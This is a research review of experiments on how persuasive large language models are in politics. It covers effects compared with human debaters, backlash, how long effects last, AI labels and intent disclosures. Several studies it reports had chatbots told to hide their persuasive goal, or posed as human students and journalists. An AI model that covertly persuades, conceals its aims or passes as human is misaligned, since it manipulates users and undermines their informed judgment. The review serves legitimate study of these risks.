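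*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* compares chatbots with campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 Americans. In the first, a conversation with a chatbot raised support for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video by a human advocate. Chatbots that argued against a $15 minimum wage raised opposition to it by 13.6 points. The advertisement on that topic failed to play, so the comparison uses an estimate of 5.9 points from an earlier sample, adjusted to resemble the new one.

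The second experiment comes closer to testing for backlash, because every chatbot argued against the participant's own view. The effects ranged from 11.8 percentage points for Grok 4 to 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the main measure is the share of people who hold the view the chatbot argued for. None of these participants held it at the start, so the measure can't detect backlash. A moderate opponent who became a strong one would count the same as an opponent who didn't move. The researchers also analysed the full five-point scale, which can register some of this movement, though not among people who had already chosen the most extreme answer.

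An LLM rated 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasive strategies, on a scale from 1 to 5. For each extra point of "argumentative framing" (the bot challenging or rebutting the participant), attitudes moved about a third of a point less on the five-point scale. Rebuttal may provoke reactance, but it is just as plausible that bots rebut more when people are already objecting.

In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with increasingly skilled human persuaders. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Ordinary online workers moved people by 4.7 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite debaters by 8.3. After practising against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters reached 9.7, still 4.1 points less than the AI. Of the people who initially opposed the assigned position,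 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. Some of those 48% would have crossed the midpoint without any persuasion, so the difference between the AI and the human groups is more useful than the 48% figure alone.

The AI may have succeeded because it wrote more, and faster, than the debaters. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. They suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less chance to resist by counterarguing. But the AI's shorter, slower replies also contained only about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more reasons to agree from the effect of less time to object.

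Earlier research had not found this advantage over humans. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference in persuasiveness between LLMs and people (0.02 SD), though results varied widely across the studies. The finding is out of date as a measure of what AI can do. The literature search ended in May 2025, so the newest model covered was Claude 3.7, and several of the studies used GPT-3 to write a single short message.

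Studies also differ on whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive nor personally tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the larger 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, while tailoring added less than half a point.

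| Experiments | Average effect | Effect on initial opponents | Effect remaining later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 9.4 attitude points | 15.2 attitude points | 36–42% after one month |
| Lin and colleagues, United States | 2–3 points of candidate preference | Larger than among supporters | About a third after one month |
| *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks* | 13.6 and 20.3 percentage points | 11.8–18.7 percentage points | Not measured |
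| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 12.9 attitude points | 48% ended in support | 14% after five to ten months |

Spoken conversations show much the same pattern. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), which tested voice conversations with an LLM, people who initially disagreed with the model shifted more than others in two of three conditions, including one where the model had no instruction to persuade anyone. The third condition showed no reliable difference.

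### Weeks and months later

Backlash could also be delayed. Someone might go along with a fluent chatbot, then think it over and feel manipulated. If enough people reacted this way, the average effect would eventually fall below zero.

The AI systems' effects on opinion shrank over time but did not disappear. After one month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and about a third remained in the American election experiment. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3) after a median of ten months. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero.

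Most of the loss seems to happen early. If an effect shrank to 40% of its size every month, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months, but 14% remained. The figures come from different models and experiments, so the comparison is rough. It does suggest that a small part of the change lasts much longer than the rest.

Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), and some may have reported the change they thought the researchers wanted. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that a wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain a difference that is still there months later. It could still explain part of the initial 12.9 points.

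There was less sign of a lasting effect on behaviour. When participants in the Save the Children experiment got another £1 about four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect an effect of the AI or the canvassers on how much they donated. The appeal had not made people regular donors, but it had not detectably put them off giving either.

About 69% of participants in the three attitude experiments answered the follow-up survey. People who resented the conversation might have ignored the invitation, which would hide some delayed backlash. But return rates did not differ between the AI and human groups, so if resentment kept people away, it did so about equally in both.

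### What an average can hide

All of these results are averages. Suppose that 80% of participants move 12 points towards the AI's position and 20% move 4 points away:

*0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × (−4) = 9.6 − 0.8 = 8.8 points*

A researcher would report a strong average effect of 8.8 points, close to those in the table, even though the conversation had pushed one in five people away.

Ratings also change at random, so counting the people whose ratings fell is not a reliable measure of backlash. In the control group of *The AI's Poker Face*, ratings before and after had a correlation of .94, which is very stable. But if answers on a 100-point scale have an SD of about 30, that correlation still implies random changes with an SD of roughly 10 points.

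The table below shows the result of adding random changes of that size, drawn from a bell curve, to three invented populations with the same average effect. In the first, everyone moves 8.8 points towards the AI's position. The second is the population with a hidden minority. In the third, half the people move 15.2 points towards the AI's position and half move 2.4 points, so the AI pushes nobody away.

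| | No persuasion | Everyone +8.8 | 80% +12, 20% −4 | Half +15.2, half +2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average change | 0 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Share whose rating falls | 50% | 19% | 22% | 23% |
| SD of the changes | 10 | 10 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| 5th percentile of the changes | −16 | −8 | −12 | −11 |

Counting falls is nearly useless here. The share is 22% when a fifth of people reverse and 23% when nobody does.

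Comparing the spread of the changes, or their variance, is better at detecting that people responded differently. If everyone responds identically, the persuaded group's changes should vary as much as the control group's. In the second population they vary more, with an SD of 11.9 instead of 10, and a few hundred people per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. But the third population produces exactly the same increase, so extra variance doesn't show that anyone responded negatively. The top of the scale also creates differences in response, because supporters who are already near 100 can barely move higher.

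Researchers can also compare quantiles, such as the 5th percentile, which only 5% of people fall below. If a large group reversed strongly, the lowest quantiles of the persuaded group would fall below those of the control group. In this example the 5th percentile rises from −16 to −12 despite the reversals, because persuasion lifted so many people who would otherwise have drifted down. A quantile test can therefore detect severe backlash but miss a mild version that affects a fifth of the audience.

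The most direct approach is subgroup analysis, which compares persuaded and control participants separately within groups such as people prone to reactance. A negative effect in that group would be good evidence of reversal, but only if the researchers had guessed correctly who would resist. With the numbers above, a subgroup's average effect is positive unless at least three-quarters of its members are resisters. If a questionnaire picks out a group in which 40% are resisters, the average effect is 0.6 × 12 − 0.4 × 4, or 5.6 points, which looks like successful persuasion.

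Each additional subgroup researchers test raises the chance of a false positive. With 49 subgroups, about two or three would cross the usual threshold for significance by luck alone. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 49, based on demographics, politics and psychology, and found that the AI significantly outperformed human persuaders in 45. This suggests the AI is skilled, but it is weak evidence on whether the AI pushed any group away from the position it argued for, because the comparison is with humans. In a group that disliked every persuader, the AI could outperform humans by putting people off less.

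The small benefit of tailoring messages is also some indirect evidence against large hidden differences in how people respond. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that tailoring helps only if different people respond to different messages, and in their 2025 experiments it added only 0.4 points. But this result concerns which argument suits whom, and a person who resents any political chatbot wouldn't be persuaded by a better-chosen argument.

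Repeated conversations with the same people would be a stronger test. Over ten conversations on different issues, the random part of a person's average change would shrink from an SD of 10 points to about 3, and someone who consistently moved away would begin to stand out. Many participants in the existing experiments had more than one session, so some of the data may already exist. The method would still miss people whose resistance depends on the topic, such as a gun owner who can be persuaded on everything except guns.

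### The people who never took part

Participants in these experiments signed up on a survey platform, agreed to the study and got paid. Many people who would hang up on a canvasser would presumably never take part, so their resistance would be missing from the data however it was analyzed.

In the published peer reviews of the paper on the American election experiment, then titled *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one referee wrote that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments. In a real campaign, the referee noted, distraction, cynicism or reluctance could make the effect smaller. Another referee asked about people who dropped out partway, because those who stayed may be the ones who like LLMs.

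Few participants dropped out, which limits how much their absence could have skewed the results. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, at most 5% of participants who had been matched with a partner failed to give a final rating. Even if all of them had left in anger and moved 20 points away from the position being argued, an average effect of 12.9 points would only have fallen to about 11.3. In two of the four studies, fewer people dropped out when talking to an AI than when talking to a human. But in the first experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks*, between 1.4% and 2% of people in the chatbot groups gave no final answer, compared with 0.25% in the control group. Some may have been annoyed, and others may just have found a conversation more work than a 30-second video.

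Screening could have removed a few more resisters. Both sets of experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues excluded people who failed a short writing task before the conversation. This keeps out careless participants, but it could also exclude people who gave curt answers because they disliked the exercise.

Far more people never signed up, and how much their absence matters depends on what the experiment is supposed to predict. Paid volunteers may be a reasonable stand-in for people who reply to a campaign bot, though payment probably keeps some of them talking longer than they otherwise would. The volunteers are a poor guide to everyone who gets the bot's first message. Even the lowest estimate for initial opponents covers only those willing to spend several minutes typing to a stranger about politics.

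To include people who ignore or resent a campaign bot's message, researchers would need to randomise the invitation instead of the conversation. They could send the bot's opening message to a random half of a large group and nothing to the other half, then later survey both halves about the issue without mentioning the bot. If 5% of recipients had the conversation and moved 10 points, the average gain across all recipients would be half a point, before subtracting any loss from irritating the others. Reliably detecting a half-point difference, with random changes of the size assumed above, would require survey answers from about 6,300 people in each half.

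## Whether knowing that the source is an AI weakens persuasion

When an AI out-persuaded champion debaters in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. If the AI did well partly because it could pass for a person, labeling it as an AI should make it less persuasive. Participants in the American election experiment did know they were talking to an AI, and the chatbots still persuaded them, but there was no comparison group that had the same conversations without knowing. To isolate the effect of knowing, researchers have to keep the words the same and change only what they tell people about the author.

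### Why a label might matter, and what the law requires

People often prefer a human to a machine when a task seems subjective or moral, because they think machines lack a mind and emotions. *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public* discusses this preference as part of algorithm aversion. Someone who thinks this way might dismiss a chatbot's case for a higher minimum wage because a chatbot has never had a job and has no convictions about pay.

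The same survey research also describes an opposite prejudice, the machine heuristic, which is the habit of assuming that computers are accurate and unbiased. An AI label could make a message more persuasive to people with that habit. A label might also have no effect, because readers judge the argument and ignore the author, or because they had already guessed that an AI wrote the message.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required some AI labels since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) sets out the duties. Companies that provide chatbots must design them to tell people they are dealing with an AI. Providers must also put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content so that software can detect it, though systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Organisations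 that use AI must tell people when they are looking at a deepfake, or at AI-generated text on a matter of public interest that has had no human review or editorial control.

The exceptions let campaigns leave a good deal of their AI use undisclosed. A chatbot needs no notice where the use of AI is obvious from the context, according to Glenbrook's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*. A party whose staff read and approve every AI-written post probably doesn't have to label the posts either. Fines for breaking the rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

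All of these notices are AI-identity disclosures. They reveal that the source is an AI, but not that it is trying to persuade anyone.

### The same message under three labels

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested such labels on 1,601 Americans recruited in July 2024. Each participant read a message about one of four policies: geoengineering, importing prescription drugs, paying college athletes, or making social media platforms liable. The researchers told some participants that "an expert AI model" had generated the message, told others that a policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about the author. In fact, GPT-4o had written all the messages, and the researchers had edited them only to correct factual errors.

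Support for the policies shifted by 9.74 attitude points on average. The study had no control group that read something unrelated, so this figure may include some drift. Drift should be the same whatever the label, so it doesn't affect the comparison between labels.

The labels made no significant difference, even though 92% of the people who saw one believed it. The table gives the differences in attitude points, with 95% confidence intervals. A negative number means the AI label reduced persuasion.

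| | All participants | Without those who disbelieved their label |
|---|---|---|
| AI label compared with no label | +0.11 (−1.73 to 1.96) | −0.09 (−1.96 to 1.78) |
| AI label compared with human label | −1.04 (−2.89 to 0.80) | −1.82 (−3.74 to 0.10) |

The first row is more relevant to a labelling law, because human-written posts would normally carry no label. For all participants, the largest reduction within the interval is 1.73 points, so the AI label reduces the message's effect by less than a fifth.

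The label could have reduced persuasion somewhat more among people who learned something from it. Without a label, 31% of participants already thought an AI had written the message, 39% thought a human had, and the rest were unsure. With the AI label, 94.6% thought an AI had written it. The label therefore changed what roughly 64% of readers believed about the source. A loss of 1.73 points across all readers would mean a loss of about 2.7 points among that group, which is still a modest part of the 9.74-point effect.

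The result in the second row is less clear. Gallegos and colleagues chose a sample size to detect a 3-point difference, so the study could easily miss a 1-point difference. The gap between the AI and human labels also nearly reaches statistical significance when people who disbelieved the label are excluded. But of the 86 people excluded, 57 had disbelieved the human label and 29 the AI label, so the remaining groups are no longer strictly comparable.

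Age was the only characteristic that seemed to matter. Older participants responded worse to the AI label than to the human label, by an estimated 3.13 points. Party, education, knowledge of the topic and experience with AI made no detectable difference. The age result is only just significant after a correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.044), and it compares the AI label with a human expert label rather than with no label. It is still worth testing again, because many of a campaign's most reliable voters are older.

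Two features of the experiment may have made the AI label less likely to weaken persuasion. The label called the model an "expert", which may have offset some of the aversion that "AI-generated" alone would have caused. The researchers also chose topics on which few people have firm views, such as geoengineering, and readers who don't much care about a topic have little reason to look for an excuse to dismiss the argument.

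### Conversations with an "expert" who was really a chatbot

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, studied people with firmer views. Their 955 participants each described a conspiracy theory they believed, or another belief that most experts reject. GPT-4o then argued against it over two rounds of chat. The researchers told half the participants that they were talking to an AI and the other half that they were talking to an "expert". They also varied whether the model wrote in a human-like style.

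Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. Boissin and colleagues report that the data favour a model without those two factors by about 500,000 to 1. The ratio is this large partly because the comparison penalises each of the six extra terms that the rejected model included for label, style and their combinations.

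People told they were talking to an "expert" may not all have assumed it was human. In comments at the end, 45% of them clearly referred to a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result. More people dropped out of the expert version (47.5%) than the AI version (42.7%), so there is no sign that the AI label drove people away. Even if everyone who dropped out had kept their original belief, the effects of the two labels would still not have differed significantly.

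A newer experiment contradicts this one. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited 554 people in Britain and the United States who disliked the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the pandemic. Claude Sonnet 4 debated the theory with them for three rounds. Some participants knew they were debating an AI. Others thought their opponent was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, an impression supported by a backstory, typing delays and occasional spelling mistakes.

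Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points when the source was labeled as an AI and by about 13 when it was labeled as human. Participants also rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human (by 0.52 SD) and more threatening to their freedom (by 0.26 SD). The researchers had predicted the opposite, expecting people to feel less defensive with a machine. In their analysis, perceived neutrality explained a good part of the gap in lost confidence, but perceived threat to freedom did not clearly explain any of it.

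The gap between the human and AI labels may be smaller than it looks. Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, but did no equivalent screening under the AI label. People who see through a deception may be harder to persuade. If all 87 had finished as confident as they began, the average drop under the human label would have been about 9 points instead of 13, not far above the 7 points under the AI label. That is an extreme assumption, so some of the gap is probably real.

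The source may matter more when the subject is health. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of research on AI and health information, reports work by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly made up for it. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of machines when their own health is at stake, and that they have also become warier of chatbots generally. If so, the results from 2024 would overstate how well AI persuades people today.

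But even in this experiment, the AI label reduced the persuasive effect without reversing it. Of the people who knew they were debating an AI, 12% went from believing the theory to doubting it, compared with fewer than 1% of people who had chatted about the fire department instead.

### Lower credibility without less persuasion

Studies of headlines gave an early reason to expect labels to have a larger effect. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports a 2023 experiment in which 1,976 Americans each saw 16 headlines, half of them true. Some participants rated how accurate the headlines were, and others rated how likely they were to share them. The label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered these ratings by 2.66 percentage points, whether the headline was true or false and whether a human or an AI had written it. Labelling false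 headlines as false lowered ratings by 9.33 points.

Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's versions of the headlines as slightly more accurate than the originals, so they did not dislike the writing itself. A second experiment found that the effect came from what people thought the label meant. The label lowered ratings when the researchers gave no explanation or said that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. It did not lower ratings when they said that AI had only polished the text or written a first draft.

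Labels on pictures have a similar effect on belief. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. In their first experiment, an "AI-Generated" label reduced belief in a post's claims by 0.14 SD but barely changed whether people said they would share the post (−0.04 SD). A photograph supports a claim only if a camera took it, so learning that an AI made the picture removes that support. But learning who wrote an argument about drug prices doesn't change how good the argument is.

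In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang showed 433 people in China eight posts about food safety and disease prevention, written by GPT-4 in the style of the social network Weibo. Half the posts were true and half repeated rumours. Some carried a red notice saying that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". Participants rated the reliability of each post from 1 to 5. The notice lowered the ratings of true posts by about 0.2 points and raised the ratings of false ones.

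Lin and Zhang think that the label makes false claims seem objective and true explanations seem cold and unaccountable. The label may simply have made people less sure of their judgment, so that they chose answers nearer the middle of the scale. That would lower the ratings of true posts and raise those of false ones, because the researchers had selected true posts that an earlier group of readers rated above 3.5 and false posts rated between 1.5 and 2.5. Either way, a label with these effects is a poor defence against misinformation. Among participants with more negative attitudes to AI, the label lowered ratings of true posts more and, on food safety, raised ratings of false posts less.

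None of these experiments measured whether a message changed anyone's view of a policy, and ratings are a poor guide to that because a reader can think less of an author and still accept the reason the author gives. Suppose someone reads that imported medicines cost half as much as domestic ones. Learning that an AI wrote this might lower her rating of the article from 75 to 70, but she still has a new reason to support imports.

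Headlines give readers much less to evaluate. A headline about a strike in Hollywood contains no argument, so readers who can't check the story must rely on its source. Some of the drop in ratings may also reflect what people think a label should do. When Altay and Gilardi asked participants to predict the effect, 62% said the labels would make headlines seem less true to them.

This explanation has limits, and it rests on comparing different experiments. In the policy experiment, the AI label didn't significantly lower ratings of accuracy either, so that experiment doesn't show that a message can lose credibility and remain as persuasive. Ballot and colleagues found that the AI label reduced both perceived neutrality and persuasion. A small loss of credibility may not weaken an argument that readers can judge for themselves, but a larger loss on a subject they care about may well make the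 argument less persuasive.

### When people resist a machine less

In some experiments, the AI label makes people less resistant to persuasion. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI chatbot and others that it was another participant. In both cases, an LLM wrote the replies and was instructed to argue against whatever the person had said first. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their views more.

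The proposed reason is that arguing with a machine seems pointless. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many explained that an AI can't really hold an opinion or that its position is hard-coded. That belief could lead someone to dismiss a chatbot for having no convictions, but on this account it helps the chatbot persuade. Someone who disagrees with a friend about morning runs defends her own view because she wants to win the friend over, and she has no such reason to defend it against a chatbot.

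According to Tomaino, people were persuaded more because they argued less. The reverse is also possible, because someone half convinced by the first reply has less to argue about. The random assignment shows that the label changed both arguing and persuasion, but not which changed first.

Some people do argue back against an AI. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) examined transcripts from an earlier experiment in which a chatbot debated conspiracy theories. Some participants pushed back because the bot seemed gullible. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Ballot and colleagues also asked people how much they had looked for flaws in the replies. Counterarguing was slightly higher under the AI label, but the difference was not significant.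 Perhaps people are less likely to argue with an AI about exercise than about a vaccine they distrust.

Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025), of Stanford and the University of Illinois Chicago, tested in *Receptive to AI* whether people are willing to listen at all, a step that comes before persuasion. In four experiments with 2,061 people, they gave participants a message that argued against their own position. For instance, people who favoured vaccines read a case against vaccination. Everyone on a given side read the same text, but some believed an AI had written it and others believed people had.

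Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, reports that people in the first two experiments were more receptive to the opposing argument when they thought it came from an AI. In the third, they were more willing to share it and to look for more information, and in the fourth, they felt less hostile towards the other side. Participants saw the AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. Tormala warns that this openness doesn't depend on whether the message is accurate, so it could help misinformation as easily as good arguments.

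People can be receptive to a message without changing their attitude. Someone can hear out the case against vaccination, share it with a friend and still support vaccines as much as before. For estimating persuasion across a whole population, these results are therefore more relevant to the share of people who engage than to how much each person's attitude changes.

The Stanford results seem to conflict with those of Ballot and colleagues, whose participants thought the AI less neutral than a human. One difference is the human in the comparison. Almost any machine seems neutral beside a person arguing for the other side of a political issue, but a trainee social worker who wants to talk about COVID-19 already looks fairly neutral. Gallegos and colleagues compared the AI with a policy expert, Boissin and colleagues with an unspecified expert, and Tomaino with another participant. Whether an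 AI label helps or hurts may therefore depend largely on whom people would otherwise think they were listening to. For a campaign, that is usually a party activist, which should favour the AI.

That advantage would be easy to lose, because it depends on people thinking that the AI is neutral and has no agenda. A campaign's chatbot is meant to persuade, and a 2026 experiment separately tested the effect of a notice disclosing that purpose. A chatbot is less persuasive after people are warned that it is politically biased, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*.

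### Labels in feeds and in chats

Labels in a social media feed often give people new information. Only 31% of readers in the policy experiment guessed that an unlabelled message came from an AI. But labels are also least reliable there. Platforms can't detect all AI-written text, they will sometimes label human writing by mistake, and a foreign influence operation has no reason to label its own posts. Altay and Gilardi point to research on fact-checking in which labelling only some false stories made the unlabelled false ones more believable. Partial AI labels could similarly lead readers to assume that a person wrote any post without one.

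Even if every AI-generated post were correctly labelled, a well-argued one would probably remain almost as persuasive. Labels would have more effect on pictures, because whether an AI made a picture bears directly on whether the event it shows happened. For false text, Altay and Gilardi's results favour labelling the claim as false over labelling it as AI-written.

Someone who opens ChatGPT and asks about immigration policy already knows the answers come from an AI, so a notice saying so adds almost nothing. The notice matters when a bot could pass for a person, as in a text message from "Anna at the campaign". The experiment on vaccine sceptics suggests that a persuader could sometimes gain a lot by posing as human, and a rule against doing so would remove that gain. But a chatbot that was openly an AI still had an effect of 7 points in that experiment.

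An AI label at the start of a conversation might also make some people stop replying. Ballot and colleagues could have missed much of this effect, because they accepted only participants who had used chatbots before. A voter who deletes every text from a bot might see the label and never read the argument. She might also think less of the campaign for using AI.

Article 50 requires providers to add machine-readable marks so that AI content can be detected. These marks could have a larger effect than any visible label if platforms used them to let people hide AI-generated posts, or to show such posts to fewer people, because this would directly reduce exposure. However, such filtering would work only on posts whose marks were still intact.

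## Whether knowing the intent to persuade weakens it

A voter who knows she is talking to a chatbot may still think it is a neutral source of information. If she also knows that a campaign has told it to change her mind, she has a reason to check its arguments as she would a salesman's. Experiments from 2026 suggest that knowing about the intent to persuade matters much more than knowing that the source is an AI, and older research on warnings helps explain why.

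### The persuasion knowledge model

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994), a paper from consumer research, describes how people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics and use this knowledge to cope with attempts to persuade them. For example, a shopper who recognises a sales tactic may revise her opinion of the seller as well as of the product.

According to the course notes *Persuasion and attitude change*, persuasion knowledge includes beliefs about which tactics persuaders use, how those tactics work on the mind, and whether they are effective and appropriate. Recognising a tactic can change what it means to the viewer. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* gives the example of advertisers who use puppies and babies to appeal to emotion. A viewer who recognises this tactic may see the puppy as a company's attempt to win her over. People get better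 at recognising tactics with age and exposure to advertising.

Under the model, people can notice an attempt to persuade them without resisting it. Someone shopping for a car expects a sales pitch and may find it useful. People also don't always notice the attempt. Campbell and Kirmani reported in 2000 that people are more likely to suspect a persuasive motive when the idea comes to mind easily and they have attention to spare. Most people have seen thousands of advertisements but use chatbots mainly to get help, so the idea that a chatbot has been instructed to persuade them probably doesn't come to mind easily, though a notice can make them aware of it.

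### Older experiments on forewarning

Psychologists have tested forewarnings since the 1960s. A forewarning can reveal that a speaker intends to persuade, the topic and the speaker's position on it, or both. In 1969 the psychologist William McGuire called the effects "frustratingly elusive". Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, pooled the experiments and found that the effects depend heavily on whether researchers measure people's opinions before or after the message.

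People warned of a persuasive message tend to shift their views towards it before it arrives, by 0.37 SD on average in 20 studies. They shift most when they expect the message to come from an expert (0.71 SD) and not at all when they expect it from someone like themselves. Wood and Quinn think people who expect to lose an argument give way early to avoid feeling gullible later. The shift mostly disappeared when researchers cancelled the message, so it is shallow.

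In 17 studies, warned people were less persuaded after the message than people who got the same message without a warning. The difference was 0.38 SD, or 9 to 10 points on an attitude scale with an SD of 25. But the message usually still had some effect. Seven studies also included people who got neither warning nor message, and the warned groups ended up 0.21 SD closer to the message's position than those people did. Together, the two figures imply that warnings removed a little under two-thirds of the persuasion. This estimate is rough, both because the figures come from different sets of studies and because a more cautious analysis of the seven can't rule out that the message had no effect on warned people.

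The average conceals large differences between conditions:

| Condition | Studies | Effect of the warning on persuasion (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 17 | −0.38 |
| Topic affects people directly | 6 | −0.92 |
| Topic doesn't affect them much | 6 | −0.01 |
| Distracting task after the warning | 3 | +0.20 (not significant) |
| Writing down thoughts after the warning | 3 | −0.64 |

In most experiments that varied how much the topic mattered, students heard about a university policy, such as a new final exam, that would start either immediately or years later. Warnings made people resist the immediate policy but had almost no effect on resistance to the distant one. The average of −0.92 includes two small experiments from 1992, with 10 and 20 people per group and implausibly large effects. Without them, it would be about −0.6, which is still substantial.

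Time to prepare helps people resist persuasion on topics they care about. In three experiments on topics that mattered to participants, a delay of 2 to 10 minutes between the warning and the message increased resistance by 0.34 SD. In the wider set of studies, a delay made no reliable difference, presumably because people with no interest in a topic don't spend the time thinking about it.

A warning can even reverse the effect of a message. In two experiments that Richard Petty and John Cacioppo published in 1977, warned participants wrote down their thoughts before the message arrived. They ended up about 0.75 SD further from its position than people who received neither warning nor message. These comparisons included only 165 people, and few voters write down their objections before reading a campaign text. But the result shows that people can become more convinced of their own view when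 they know an argument against it is coming.

Most of these findings fit reactance theory poorly. A stated intent to persuade should threaten people's freedom more than an announcement of the topic, yet warnings of intent alone (−0.45 SD) worked about as well as warnings that gave only the topic and the speaker's position (−0.42). Resentment at pressure also shouldn't require thought about the topic, but a distracting task removed the effect. Wood and Quinn still leave the question open because few of the original researchers measured what their participants felt.

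### Disclosing a chatbot's instructions

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested a warning on a recent chatbot, days before Article 50 of the AI Act took effect. Their 1,500 British participants each rated one of 60 policies, discussed it with GPT-5.6 Terra for two to six rounds, and rated it again. The researchers instructed the model to persuade people with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that persuasion was its goal. They took these instructions, the policies and the rating scales from the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

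All participants used the same chatbot but saw different notices. About a third saw none. Another third saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge before the chat and a banner throughout it. For the rest, the researchers added an intent disclosure to the same card. The disclosure began "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", then stated which position the chatbot would argue for and that it had been instructed to conceal its aim. The card also quoted part of those instructions. The server running the chatbot had no information about which notice a participant had seen, so the chatbot couldn't adapt to it.

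Support for the policy rose by 12.6 attitude points without a notice, by 13.1 with the AI label and by 6.3 with the intent disclosure. After adjusting for people's initial attitudes, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.83 points compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.40 to 9.26).

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also used an equivalence test to show that the label by itself has no important effect. An ordinary non-significant result can't establish this, because a small study may miss an effect. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out every effect above a size chosen in advance, in this case 3.7 points in either direction. The estimated difference between the label and no notice was 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08, well within that range. Based on this interval, the label removed at most about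 2 of the 12.6 points.

The label failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. Among participants who saw no label, 98% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% remembered seeing an AI label.

The estimate that the disclosure halved the chatbot's effect is only approximate, because no group had a conversation about something unrelated. If ratings would have risen by 2 points even after an unrelated conversation, the chatbot's real effect was 10.6 points without a notice and 4.3 with the disclosure, a reduction of about 60%.

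### More arguing, hardly more anger

The disclosure also affected how people experienced the conversation. The table shows differences between groups, on seven-point scales except where noted. The last column gives the effect of the intent disclosure in standard deviations.

| | AI label compared with no notice | Intent disclosure compared with AI label | The same, in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion knowledge | −0.14 | +0.71 | +0.49 |
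| Sense of being manipulated | +0.05 | +0.62 | +0.36 |
| Counterarguing | +0.15 | +0.49 | +0.31 |
| Warmth towards the chatbot (0 to 100) | +1.35 | −5.02 | −0.22 |
| Anger | +0.02 | +0.13 | +0.11 |

All the effects of the intent disclosure are statistically significant except the one on anger (*p* = 0.083). Anger averaged between 1.7 and 1.9 in all three groups, near the bottom of the scale. People mainly looked for flaws in the arguments and thought of facts that contradicted them, which is closer to ordinary critical thinking than to reactance. If the disclosure had worked by arousing reactance, anger and negative thoughts should have risen together, as they do when a message tells people what they "must" do.

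The transcripts support this. In the group that saw the disclosure, 15.5% of people openly disagreed with the chatbot, using phrases such as "not convinced" or "I doubt", compared with 7.5% of those who saw only the label. The disclosure group believed less of what the chatbot said even though they heard at least as much from it, writing slightly more messages than people who had seen no notice (3.4 compared with 3.0).

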